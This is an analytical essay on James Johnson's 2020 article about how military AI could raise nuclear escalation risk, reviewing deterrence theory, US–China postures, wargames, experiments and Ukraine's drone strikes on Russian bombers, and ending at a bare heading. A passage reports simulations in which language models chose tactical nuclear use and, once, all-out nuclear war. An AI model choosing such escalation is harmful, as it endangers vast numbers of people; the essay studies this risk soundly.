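# James Johnson's "Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability" (2020)

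## What is the article, and what does it mean by strategic stability?

*Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* is an article by the security scholar James S. Johnson about how artificial intelligence (AI) in non-nuclear weapons could raise the risk of nuclear war. It came out on 25 February 2020 as the feature article in the spring issue of *Strategic Studies Quarterly* (volume 14, number 1, pages 16–39), a journal that the US Air Force sponsors and Air University Press publishes. Johnson was then a postdoctoral research fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and had already written a book on US–Chinese military relations. He later taught at Dublin City University and then at the University of Aberdeen, according to the biographical note to his *In the AI age, the world must work together*.

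Johnson's accepted manuscript is dated 8 July 2019 in its header. The Dublin repository where Johnson (2020) deposited a copy of *Artificial Intelligence* lists the article as refereed. In two footnotes, he thanks an anonymous reviewer for cautions about what current technology can do. The journal prints the usual disclaimer that its authors do not speak for the Air Force.

Johnson argues that AI-enhanced conventional weapons will make unintended nuclear escalation more likely, because nuclear and conventional forces now share so much that an attack on one can endanger the other. He also expects AI to speed up warfare, further undermining strategic stability and raising the risk of a nuclear confrontation. He therefore writes mostly about AI outside the nuclear arsenal, and by AI he chiefly means machine learning that recognises targets, steers vehicles and sifts intelligence. The debate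 has since shifted somewhat. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes a growing literature on bringing AI, particularly large language models, into the nuclear domain itself.

Johnson's method is conceptual. He makes four general claims about military AI, divides its uses into operational and strategic ones, and then reasons through scenarios, with 103 notes in support. He does not build a formal model, analyse a dataset or estimate probabilities. He also cautions that his cases do not assume that armed forces can field these systems soon.

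The article is inconsistent about how many examples it covers. In the introduction, Johnson promises two, swarming autonomous weapons and hypersonic missiles. Two pages later he announces "three case studies", but he presents only two. The manuscript has the same error, so it wasn't corrected in editing. Johnson refers readers in a footnote to his separate article on AI and cyber operations, which may have been the subject of a third case, though this is a guess. He also calls the link between military AI and inadvertent escalation "missing" from the literature, then lists six exceptions in a note, including one of his own.

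### First-strike stability

Strategic stability usually means that no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first. Some authors also require that none has reason to build up its arsenal. Its narrow core is first-strike stability, which means that neither side gains by launching nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis.

The concept grew out of American worry about surprise attack. Michael Gerson traces its history in Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*, a collection from the US Army War College, starting with two books from 1946. Bernard Brodie saw atomic bombs mainly as a threat to cities and thought the prospect of retaliation would make an attack pointless. William Borden expected a war between air bases, in which each side would aim its bombs at the other's nuclear forces and a surprise attack could decide the outcome. The problem of strategic stability combines the two views,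 because retaliation deters an attack only if the weapons needed to retaliate survive it.

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A large arsenal does not guarantee it. By Gerson's figures, the United States had 1,169 atomic weapons in 1953 and the Soviet Union had 120, yet officials in Washington still feared that a surprise attack might eliminate the American lead.

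The decisive step was to look at the problem from both sides. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, dealt mostly with the weakness of American forces. But in one paragraph near the end, which Gerson reproduces, he asked what would happen if both sides were vulnerable. He compared the result to a gun duel in a Western. Whoever shoots first walks away unhurt, and neither side can reasonably hope to survive otherwise, so delay is extremely risky for both. But an attacker who is sure to suffer catastrophic damage in return has strong reason to hold fire.

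In *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, also from 1958, Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who worked with RAND, argued that the main motive for starting a nuclear war might be the belief that the other side was about to start one. One state may prepare to strike only because it fears its rival, and the rival, seeing this, then has a reason to strike sooner. Schelling gave a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* to this "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Each side should therefore want its opponent to feel confident that it could retaliate. Schelling called a weapon "good" if it could only hurt people and "bad" if it could destroy the other side's striking force, because a bad weapon rewards whoever shoots first. Attacks on an adversary's nuclear forces and their support systems, rather than its cities, are now called counterforce.

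Glenn Kent and David Thaler defined first-strike stability at the end of the Cold War, and Colby quotes their definition in his chapter. First-strike stability exists when neither leader thinks the posture of forces puts pressure on the other to strike first in a crisis, and neither sees an advantage in striking first to avoid the worse outcome of being struck.

A small calculation makes the logic visible. It is an illustration and does not come from Johnson, whose article contains no calculation of this kind. Suppose that a state in a crisis estimates the probability of a rival's attack at *p*. If the state strikes first, it bears a cost *S*, mostly from whatever retaliation the rival can still mount. If it waits and the rival attacks, it bears a cost *W*. If it waits and no attack comes, it bears no cost. The expected cost of waiting is *p* × *W*, so striking first looks better when *p*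 × *W* is greater than *S*, that is, when

*p* > *S*/*W*.

Suppose *S* is 80 and *W* is 100. The threshold is then 0.80, so the state pre-empts only if it thinks an attack is more than 80 per cent likely. Now suppose the state comes to fear that an attack would destroy its arsenal unused and leave it at the rival's mercy. Being struck first now looks worse, so *W* rises to 160 and the threshold falls to 0.50. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 0.6 would have waited in the first case, where the expected loss is 60 from waiting and 80 from striking. In the second case, the expected loss from waiting is 96, so the same leader strikes even though their estimate of the rival's intentions hasn't changed.

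The numbers are arbitrary, and the calculation leaves out diplomacy, allies and the option of waiting an hour for better information, but it reproduces the main points of the theory. If *S* is as large as *W*, no level of suspicion makes striking first the better choice. A weapon that promises to disarm the rival lowers *S*, so its owner needs less suspicion to reach the threshold for striking first. *W* depends on what a leader believes about the survival of the arsenal, so a false belief that it is vulnerable does as much harm as a true one. The rival can do the same calculation, and if it sees that the threshold has dropped, it has reason to raise its own estimate of an attack, which is the reciprocal fear Schelling described.

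The theory had a weakness from the start. American analysts had very little evidence about how Soviet leaders thought about vulnerability, as Gerson points out, and assumed that they would reason as American leaders did. Johnson has the same problem with China, and concedes at one point that testing his scenario would require a better understanding of Chinese thinking.

### Wider meanings of the term

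Few people dispute that first-strike stability is worth having, but they disagree about what else "strategic stability" should cover. Crisis stability is a closely related idea that covers psychological and other pressures that could push a crisis out of control. Arms race stability means that neither side's weapons programmes look like a bid for superiority, so neither has to build more in response.

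Colby argues that first-strike stability alone is not enough, and may even be dangerous. During the Cold War, the United States relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first to protect its allies against larger Soviet conventional forces. If nobody had a reason to use nuclear weapons first, a conventional invasion would look safer to the invader. A state might also come to believe that nuclear weapons no longer mattered, cross a rival's red line with conventional forces, and provoke a nuclear response. Colby therefore defines stability as a situation in which no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons except to defend its vital interests. Others in the Cold War debate rejected the concept of stability as a delusion that would weaken deterrence.

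Governments have not settled what the term means either. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), when it held a discussion of the Colby and Gerson volume, noted that the Obama administration had put strategic stability at the centre of its nuclear relations with Russia and China while experts still disagreed about what it meant and whether it was a sound basis for policy. At the Air University itself, Ewers (2016), in *Ensuring Strategic Stability in the Second Nuclear Age*, found no clear and concise definition and listed the variants in use, including deterrence stability and regional stability. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), in discussing Russian doctrine, quotes the familiar demand that talks cover every factor that influences strategic stability, "without exception", which is broad enough to make almost any weapon or policy relevant.

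Any claim about AI's effect on strategic stability depends on how the term is defined. A sensor network that could find hidden missile launchers would damage first-strike stability. If the threatened state responded by building more launchers, arms race stability would suffer too, even though the larger arsenal might restore the state's confidence that some launchers would survive. An American threat of limited nuclear use on behalf of an ally is compatible with stability under Colby's definition, but would be a source of danger if stability means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first.

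### What Johnson takes from the theory

Johnson does not choose among these meanings. In his second footnote, he notes only that political scientists have defined strategic stability in many ways, and cites the Colby and Gerson volume. He cites no work by Wohlstetter or Schelling in his notes. He does use the phrase "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in a passage on hypersonic missiles, but the attached note cites another of his own articles.

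Johnson mostly uses the first-strike meaning. He often returns to whether a state trusts its second-strike capability, and to "use-them-or-lose-them" situations, in which a state may fire its nuclear weapons because it expects to lose them. In terms of the illustration above, he claims that AI raises *W*, possibly only in the mind of the weaker side. This is a recognisable and respectable use of the theory, but a definition would still have helped. At one point Johnson warns that doubts about survival could trigger a "retaliatory first strike", which conflates pre-emption and retaliation, the two things the theory is meant to distinguish.

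Johnson is more careful about escalation. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately does something that it doesn't expect the other side to see as escalatory. For instance, an air force might bomb a radar to protect its pilots without realising that the enemy also uses that radar to detect nuclear missiles. Johnson takes the concept from Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, and also cites a RAND study and Lawrence Freedman's history of nuclear strategy. Accidental escalation comes from an error or malfunction, such as a software fault that sends a drone to the wrong target. Johnson mentions accidental escalation alongside inadvertent escalation but never defines it. The omission matters because he promises an argument about inadvertent escalation in his abstract, but the danger he calls most pressing is the premature adoption of unreliable AI, which causes accidents.

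Johnson describes conflict as a ladder with nuclear war towards the top, an image he borrows from Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965). He reasons that because commanders want tight control over each rung, they ought to resist handing decisions to machines, unless their fear of falling behind a rival outweighs their caution.

Entanglement, or commingling, is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, or of their sensors and command systems, so that an attack on one threatens the other. Johnson defines it in a footnote that leaves strategic stability undefined. His definition covers missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and non-nuclear forces that share support structures, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons or to their command, control, communications and intelligence systems (C3I), through which leaders receive warning and direct their forces.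 He gives no source for it. Of the scholars in his notes, James Acton is the most closely associated with the idea. Johnson later cites Acton's edited volume *Entanglement* (2017) on the state of hypersonic technology and on Chinese interest in launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors indicate an incoming attack. He does not cite Acton's 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement*, on how vulnerable command systems raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

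Johnson's argument also involves the security dilemma, though he never uses the term. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less secure. Johnson imagines American underwater drones with orders to threaten only China's conventionally armed submarines, and suggests that Chinese commanders might still fear for their small fleet of nuclear-armed submarines. He also expects a state that doubts its second-strike capability to be more willing to put autonomous systems into its own nuclear forces, and a rival would then have to worry about those systems.

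## How is AI supposed to make nuclear war more likely?

Johnson expects AI to amplify the destabilising effects of advanced weapons that states already have, but doubts that it will change the strategic balance by itself. He thinks a state's beliefs about a rival's AI matter as well as the AI's actual capabilities. He expects rivalry among several nuclear powers to add to the instability, and warns that this rivalry will tempt states to field AI before they have made it safe, because each fears falling behind.

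### Two routes to escalation

Johnson describes two ways AI could lead to nuclear war, by speeding up warfare and by making states fear for their nuclear arsenals. He does not separate the two, but they depend on different things.

AI could make nuclear war more likely by speeding up combat, because it shortens the time a military needs to find a target, decide what to do and strike. A side that waits for human approval at every step risks losing to one that doesn't, so both come under pressure to let machines do more. Johnson quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, but that it might have to reconsider if a competitor proved more willing to do so. At some point the fighting moves too fast for commanders to control or even follow. Deterrence depends on each side reading the other's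 signals correctly, and at that speed nobody has time to do so. Johnson accepts that, for now, humans still decide whether to escalate, but he worries that they will decide late and with a poor grasp of what has happened.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983, which Horowitz retells, is the standard example of why human judgement matters. An early-warning system showed an incoming American attack, but the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction.

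In the fear route, a state loses confidence that it could retaliate after an attack, because AI helps sensors, drones and precise missiles find and hit its nuclear forces, or because it believes AI does. This can happen without fast combat. The state may then adopt launch on warning, drop a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, or prepare to fight a nuclear war rather than only deter one. In a crisis, fear of losing its weapons may push it to strike first. The routes can also combine. A state that has adopted launch on warning has only minutes to decide, so a fast conventional battle that damages its radars becomes much more dangerous.

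In a footnote, Johnson adds that these cycles of escalation are unlikely if one side has no autonomous weapons. That makes sense if escalation comes from machines on both sides reacting quickly to each other. But Johnson attaches the footnote to a sentence about a state's fear for its arsenal, where it makes little sense, because a state without autonomous weapons has, if anything, more to fear from a rival that has them.

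Two of Johnson's notes also seem at odds with his warning about hasty adoption. In one, he writes that the US military cancelled Tacit Rainbow, an anti-radar missile with some autonomous features, in 1991, largely because of the risk of error. In the other, he predicts that Pentagon rules and the culture of the armed services will probably slow the adoption of AI. Both suggest that competition doesn't always lead to hasty adoption, at least in the United States.

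### Why the United States and China?

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 nuclear warheads. The United States has around 3,700, according to figures in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The gap was wider when Johnson wrote, and he reasons that a state with few weapons will worry sooner about losing them. Russia, with around 4,300 warheads, has less reason to worry.

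The two countries also use some command and sensor systems for both nuclear and conventional forces. Johnson, citing the political scientist Avery Goldstein, argues that each side would have strong reasons to attack the other's systems early in a war. An attack meant to win the conventional battle could then look like preparation for nuclear war.

Johnson also thinks suspicion makes nuclear war more likely. Chinese analysts, he reports, fear that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could together disarm China without the use of nuclear weapons. They also see the American hypersonic programme as a coherent plan aimed at China, which Johnson considers a misperception. He concludes that Beijing would tend to read an ambiguous event as an attack on its nuclear forces. His closest real example is China's seizure of an American underwater drone in 2016, which he says Chinese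 reports explained by the threat to the country's missile submarines. If so, fear for its arsenal did affect what China did, but seizing a drone is far short of using nuclear weapons.

Since then, China has moved in the direction that Johnson feared. In its December 2025 annual report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon judged that China had probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which it described as similar to launch on warning (quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*). Among the findings, Erickson (2025) lists detection of an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and an alert within three to four minutes. Breaking Defense reported that China has also likely loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles to support the posture. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank,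 also cites the Pentagon's findings that China launched several missiles in quick succession from a training centre in December 2024 and probably added to its early-warning satellites.

None of these accounts lists AI as a cause. They attribute the new capability to satellites, silos and launch drills. The omission is only weak evidence against a role for AI, because the Pentagon cut the nuclear section down to newer information, as Korda (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*. But there is a plausible explanation that doesn't involve AI. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that the size and shape of the country's nuclear force have followed its leaders' view of the main adversary since the 1960s. On that reading, China is expanding its force because its leaders now see the United States as the main adversary, rather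 than, as many in Washington believe, to reach parity quickly.

Zhang's explanation is compatible with Johnson's belief that Beijing fears American conventional weapons, but it makes China's new posture weak evidence about AI. Johnson cites a 2017 book as evidence of calls within China to adopt launch on warning, so the trend began before most of the weapons he describes existed.

### How much risk does AI add?

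Johnson concedes that faster warfare, shorter decision times and the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "would have likely occurred" without AI, and he calls AI a force multiplier of these trends rather than their cause. This is a sensible position, but he offers no way to tell how large the multiplier is. As an illustration, if the yearly risk of nuclear war between two states were 0.2 per cent without AI, multiplying it by 1.1 would add 0.02 percentage points, while multiplying it by 3 would add 0.4 points, twenty times as much. Johnson's claim would be true in both cases, but a government would have good reason to treat the second as an emergency and the first as a minor part of a larger problem.

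Johnson's claim about perception is even harder to pin down, partly because he makes both a weaker and a stronger version of it. Early in the article, he writes that AI's effects will depend "as much" on what states perceive as on what AI can do. In the conclusion, he writes that they depend on perceptions "rather than actual capability". The weaker version is hard to dispute, since leaders act on what they believe, but the stronger one is probably false. Leaders usually revise their beliefs about a weapon in response to tests, exercises and intelligence, so actual capability influences perception over time. A system that could find hidden missiles would also be dangerous to a state that had never heard of it.

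Johnson also says that overestimating and underestimating AI are both destabilising. A state that overestimates a rival's AI may fear for its arsenal, and one that underestimates immature, accident-prone systems may be surprised by them. Both are possible, but if overestimates, underestimates and accurate beliefs in a real threat all raise the risk, almost any crisis would fit the theory.

The claim could still fail a test specified in advance. For example, historians might find that Chinese leaders believed American AI threatened their missiles but did not change alert levels, launch plans or the size of the force. Or they might find that changes in posture closely followed demonstrated capabilities and not announcements. Either finding would count against the strong version of the claim, and the first would also count against the weak version. Finding out would require evidence about private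 deliberations in Beijing, which outsiders rarely get.

### Would armed forces give up control?

Horowitz, who served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024, replies that many of the alarming scenarios would happen only if armed forces acted against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work, and they want full control of the most destructive ones. Leaders avoid commitments that would stop them from choosing whether to escalate. He notes that the American military has already been slower to adopt AI because it is hard to validate.

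He also argues that software that recognises a missile launch sooner can help, because it gives a leader more time to think and so makes a hasty response to a false alarm less likely. But earlier warning can also add risk, as with China's new warning system. An alert within four minutes leaves most of an intercontinental missile's flight of roughly half an hour for deliberation, but it also makes launch on warning possible, and with it a mistaken launch that couldn't happen if the leader learned of an attack only when the missiles landed.

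Horowitz thinks that how far states take risks with AI depends mainly on how confident they are in their second-strike forces. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little to gain from unreliable automation, while an insecure one, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, might find it more tempting. Johnson largely agrees about insecure states, but the two disagree about whether AI will itself destroy the confidence that Horowitz's argument depends on. If it does, the states that most need to be cautious will become less so.

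Horowitz is least convincing on conventional war. He argues that even a rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, because war plans already allow for setbacks. He then concedes that when nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, a purely conventional conflict could put nuclear forces at risk. Johnson's argument centres on this risk, but Horowitz gives it only one sentence. He also accepts in his conclusion that conventional uses of AI could strain stability even if every state took the greatest care with AI in its nuclear forces. His reply is a strong objection to the idea that states will rush to automate their nuclear arsenals, but it does little to answer the danger from entangling nuclear and conventional systems.

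Diplomacy has the same gap. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Donald Trump is not known to have rescinded the agreement, according to a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions (AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*). In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having made some such commitment.

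These pledges address the risk that a machine launches nuclear weapons, or that no human is left to question a false warning, as Petrov did. They don't cover Johnson's conventional route, in which a human decides to launch. For example, if American drones destroyed a Chinese radar used for both air defence and nuclear warning, China's leader could conclude that a nuclear attack was coming and order a launch without anyone breaking a pledge.

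The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) makes this criticism in general terms, arguing that autonomous weapons and AI decision aids create paths to nuclear escalation that the main risk-reduction efforts don't adequately address. The association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes, among other things, moving away from postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation. That would help more in Johnson's scenario than another promise of human control, because the leader would have time to find out what had happened to the radar.

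### Wargames and experiments

No experiment can test Johnson's whole argument, but several studies test parts of it. In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study of conventional crises that drew on a wargame. Players had autonomous systems and could set how much autonomy to allow them. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation, which is the first half of Johnson's speed route. Players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. This complicates Horowitz's argument, because it suggests that commanders may use their control over these systems as a bargaining tool as well as try to keep it. A single exploratory game can show only that the mechanism is possible, not how often it would operate. Because the study covered conventional conflict, it also did not test the step to nuclear use.

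Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. Respondents all read a vague threat first, then an explicit nuclear threat that either left the decision to Vladimir Putin or gave it to an AI system that would launch automatically.

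In a sample of 800 members of the public, people thought a Russian nuclear strike was 12.3 percentage points more likely when the threat was automated than when it was explicit but under human control. With automation, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent without it. Automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by over 13 points. In a second sample of about 1,060 people, who read a more cautiously worded version, the effect on beliefs persisted, but the effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

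The third sample was 117 members of the British parliament, whose views bear more directly on policy. They put the chance of a strike at about the same level with automation (39.1 per cent) as without it (38.5 per cent), and they did not see a significantly greater risk of accidents. Even so, they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated.

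The experiments bear on Johnson's claim that beliefs about AI matter apart from its performance, since respondents reacted to a hypothetical machine. The results support this claim for the public but are mixed for politicians. However, the experiments concern automated nuclear launch and attempts at blackmail, while Johnson writes mainly about conventional weapons and fear of a disarming attack. The results also complicate Horowitz's own reply, because they give leaders a possible reason to limit their own choices in advance. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz still think that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. But they add that AI could make conventional war so fast that a state fearing rapid defeat would automate its nuclear command, which is very close to Johnson's argument.

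In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models that were then at the frontier, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises over 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

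GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully isolate the deadlines' effect. The result is also hard to read as support for Johnson's argument that speed makes nuclear war more likely. A deadline limited how long a losing side had to recover, not how long the model could think about each move, so the pressure it created is closer to the pressure to use weapons or lose them.

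All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two cases, GPT-5.2 made an already extreme choice, and a simulated accident raised it to the top of the scale. In the third, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. These cases match Johnson's worries about accidents and reciprocal fear quite well, but there are only three of them. The decision-makers were also language models, whereas in Johnson's scenarios humans decide under the influence of machines.

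### Are today's systems still brittle?

In 2020, Johnson called the technical limits of machine learning the main risk to stability. He described it as brittle, inflexible, unpredictable, hard to explain, and vulnerable to bias and to deliberate corruption of its data. "Inflexible" no longer fits the best systems. The models in Payne's games predicted their opponents' moves, bluffed, and adapted to circumstances nobody had programmed in detail. They also produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, which is far more material for an explanation than an image recogniser provides. But Payne acknowledges that the reasons a model writes down may not be the real cause of its choices.

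The description of AI as "unpredictable" has held up better. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation, in many versions, and put each question to each model five times. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the questions, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. Some of the variation comes from the study's design, since the researchers shuffled the options each time and left the models' usual randomness in place. Even so, a model that may change its recommendation about nuclear threats when asked again is a poor guide in a crisis. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the scenario included added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

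It is also still very hard to make AI systems resist an enemy who manipulates their inputs, and there are no data from which they could learn to fight a nuclear war, as AI Frontiers points out. However, all this evidence concerns language models that might advise commanders. Johnson mostly had in mind software that recognises targets and steers vehicles, and its reliability is a separate matter.

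Better AI would not remove the danger Johnson describes. Horowitz observes that faster progress could make accidents less likely but also make surveillance of nuclear forces more effective. A target recogniser that rarely makes mistakes is less likely to start a war by accident, but it is also better at finding missile launchers, so the country that owns them has more reason to fear it.

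## Do drone swarms and hypersonic missiles bear the argument out?

Johnson applies his argument to two kinds of weapon, starting with drone swarms, which are groups of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate to carry out a mission. He describes four ways to use them against a nuclear-armed rival. A swarm could find and track mobile missile launchers and their command systems. It could help nuclear or conventional missiles reach their targets. It could jam or destroy air defences and warning radars ahead of a disarming attack. At sea, drones above, on and below the surface could hunt submarines.

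Helping to deliver nuclear weapons is the least convincing of these uses. Johnson's examples are Poseidon, a large nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is developing, and the American B-21 bomber, which might one day fly without a crew. Neither is a swarm. Horowitz notes that in 2016 the general in charge of US Air Force bombers said he was planning on a crewed B-21. Horowitz also argues that uncrewed nuclear craft able to stay out for months could make a small arsenal harder to destroy, which would help stability if their owner could control them.

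Swarms could also protect a nuclear force. Johnson mentions that they might act as decoys or absorb incoming missiles, but he doesn't consider that a weak nuclear state using them to shield its launchers would have less reason to fear a first strike. The case against swarms therefore depends mostly on their use in finding submarines and mobile launchers, which survive mainly because they are hard to find.

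### Can drones find submarines and mobile launchers?

Johnson's main example is a Chinese commander who fears that American drones threaten China's few missile submarines. He adds that it would matter little whether the drones were armed or only tracked the submarines. This is plausible, because a navy that can follow a submarine can usually sink it. The fear would be just as strong if China had no drones of its own, so Johnson's footnote about states without autonomous weapons can't apply here.

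He then qualifies the example heavily. Drones' sensors probably can't detect deeply submerged submarines reliably, their batteries limit their range, and the ocean is so large that even a big swarm might have a negligible chance of success. But he also quotes the British rear admiral John Gower, who thought a fairly even spread of sensors might make searching the open ocean viable. Drones could also wait at chokepoints for submarines leaving port, though Johnson considers it implausible that today's slow long-range drones could then trail them. His most concrete evidence is Sea Hunter, an American uncrewed ship, but another of his notes describes the programme behind it as an effort to track quiet diesel-electric submarines, not the kind that carry China's nuclear missiles.

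Horowitz is also sceptical. An underwater drone has to be quiet and stay out for a long time, with little room for power or equipment, and communication underwater is difficult. He thinks batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve before there could be enough sensors to watch even the known chokepoints that British and Chinese submarines must use. The objection is strong because geography makes China's submarines easier to look for than most. AI could still help to interpret what the sensors pick up, but only when a submarine is within range of one. The US Office of Naval Research has tried to train software to track better than humans.

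On land, Horowitz points out that knowing where a launcher is isn't enough, because it may have moved by the time a missile arrives. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, an attacker takes 10 minutes to confirm a sighting and order a strike, and the missile flies for 30 minutes. The launcher could then be anywhere in an area of about 2,200 square kilometres. If AI cut the 10 minutes to one, the area would shrink to about 1,300 square kilometres, still far too large for a single conventional warhead to cover.

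AI would help more if drones kept the launcher in view and the missile could change course in flight, which Johnson suggests may become possible. A warhead that scatters particles might also help. In *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (2015), James Acton expected such a warhead to destroy a mobile missile from much further away than an explosive one could. But the drones would have to survive over hostile territory while the defender tried to hide its launchers, shoot the drones down and jam their signals.

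A disarming attack would also have to destroy nearly every launcher at about the same time. If a state has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is only 0.6 per cent. Those odds ought to deter most attackers, but the defender may still doubt that five missiles could get through American missile defences. Horowitz also concedes that the danger would grow if AI, batteries and communications all improved faster than most experts expect.

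### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

In two other notes, Johnson made forecasts that events have since tested. He thought drones' short range and small payloads made them unlikely to become a credible threat to "nuclear assets (or other hardened targets)" within about five years. He also wrote that many nuclear facilities are too far inland for drones to attack unless another platform carries them in.

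The five-year forecast failed for aircraft. Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable Tu-22M3 bombers in July and August 2023, according to *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues attribute the August strike to drones and describe damage from probable drone attacks in early 2025 at two bases for Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads. But parked aircraft and the tents at the missile bases are soft targets, and these attacks don't suggest that small drones could destroy a missile in a silo.

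Johnson's note about launching drones from another platform has held up much better. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from cargo trucks it had positioned near Russian air bases, having smuggled the drones into Russia. They struck four bases, two of them more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. CSIS reports that the planning took over 18 months.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Ukrainian officials said that the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. American officials estimated that they hit up to 20 and destroyed around 10, according to Air Data News' *Ukrainian drone attack on Russia reportedly destroyed a dozen planes, US says*. Analysts at the defence publisher Janes confirmed that at least 22 were heavily damaged or destroyed, according to *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* The Carnegie Endowment counted at least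 seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers among the losses. Ukraine also claimed to have attacked the newer Tu-160, but the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* found no visual evidence that it destroyed any.

AI seems to have played a small part in the raid. CSIS wrote within days that the drones found and struck their targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. The Ukrainian security service described a smaller role for AI, saying in a statement quoted by Janes that some drones switched to it to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. Janes thinks operators probably steered the drones on their final approach, and Winberg's *We have the technology* also describes human pilots and GPS-assisted routes rather than autonomous targeting. More generally, drones with machine learning still needed an operator's guidance in mid-2025,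 according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

The later accounts are more convincing than the early one because they draw on videos and details that Ukraine released. The drones probably weren't a swarm in the strict sense either, since there is little sign that they coordinated with one another. The raid is therefore good evidence that cheap drones can destroy nuclear-capable bombers, but weak evidence about what AI adds.

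Russia's public response was muted. Its deputy foreign minister urged the United States and Britain to help stop further escalation, and Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that he would respond. CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture, but judged that the raid met a condition for nuclear use in Russian doctrine, which covers attacks on infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response.

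The raid probably didn't come close to disrupting one. The seven heavy bombers in Carnegie's count are about 11 per cent of the roughly 65 that CSIS lists in the nuclear role. Bombers also matter less to Russia than missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 200 of its 1,796 deployed strategic warheads are at bomber bases, so nearly 1,600 would remain even if Russia lost all its bombers. Russia had no reason to think it had lost the ability to retaliate, so the raid didn't test Johnson's claim about states that think they have.

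Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons to follow up an attack with. Johnson's scenario involves a rival that might be preparing to destroy the rest of a country's nuclear forces, as the United States might appear to be doing in a war with China. Ukraine's strike on Russian early-warning radars in May 2024 came somewhat closer to this scenario, since Russia uses them to detect nuclear launches. CSIS reports that Moscow warned Washington of an "asymmetrical" response to that strike, and that it generally reacts more strongly when it believes the West was involved in an attack. This fits Johnson's argument quite well, because an attack on nuclear systems is more alarming when the country behind it could also launch a disarming strike.

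Carnegie was too confident in concluding that attacks of this kind will not provoke a Russian nuclear response in a local conventional war. If each attack had an independent 10 per cent chance of provoking one, there would still be a 59 per cent chance that none of the five (July and August 2023, May 2024, early 2025 and June 2025) would do so. Five attacks without a nuclear response show that escalation isn't automatic, but they are too few to show that the risk is small.

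*The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* is more pessimistic, arguing that the most significant aspect of the raid is that it could happen at all. Russia's arsenal did fail to deter a non-nuclear state from attacking nuclear-capable bombers, but first-strike stability seems to have held.

### One missile launch, three ambiguities

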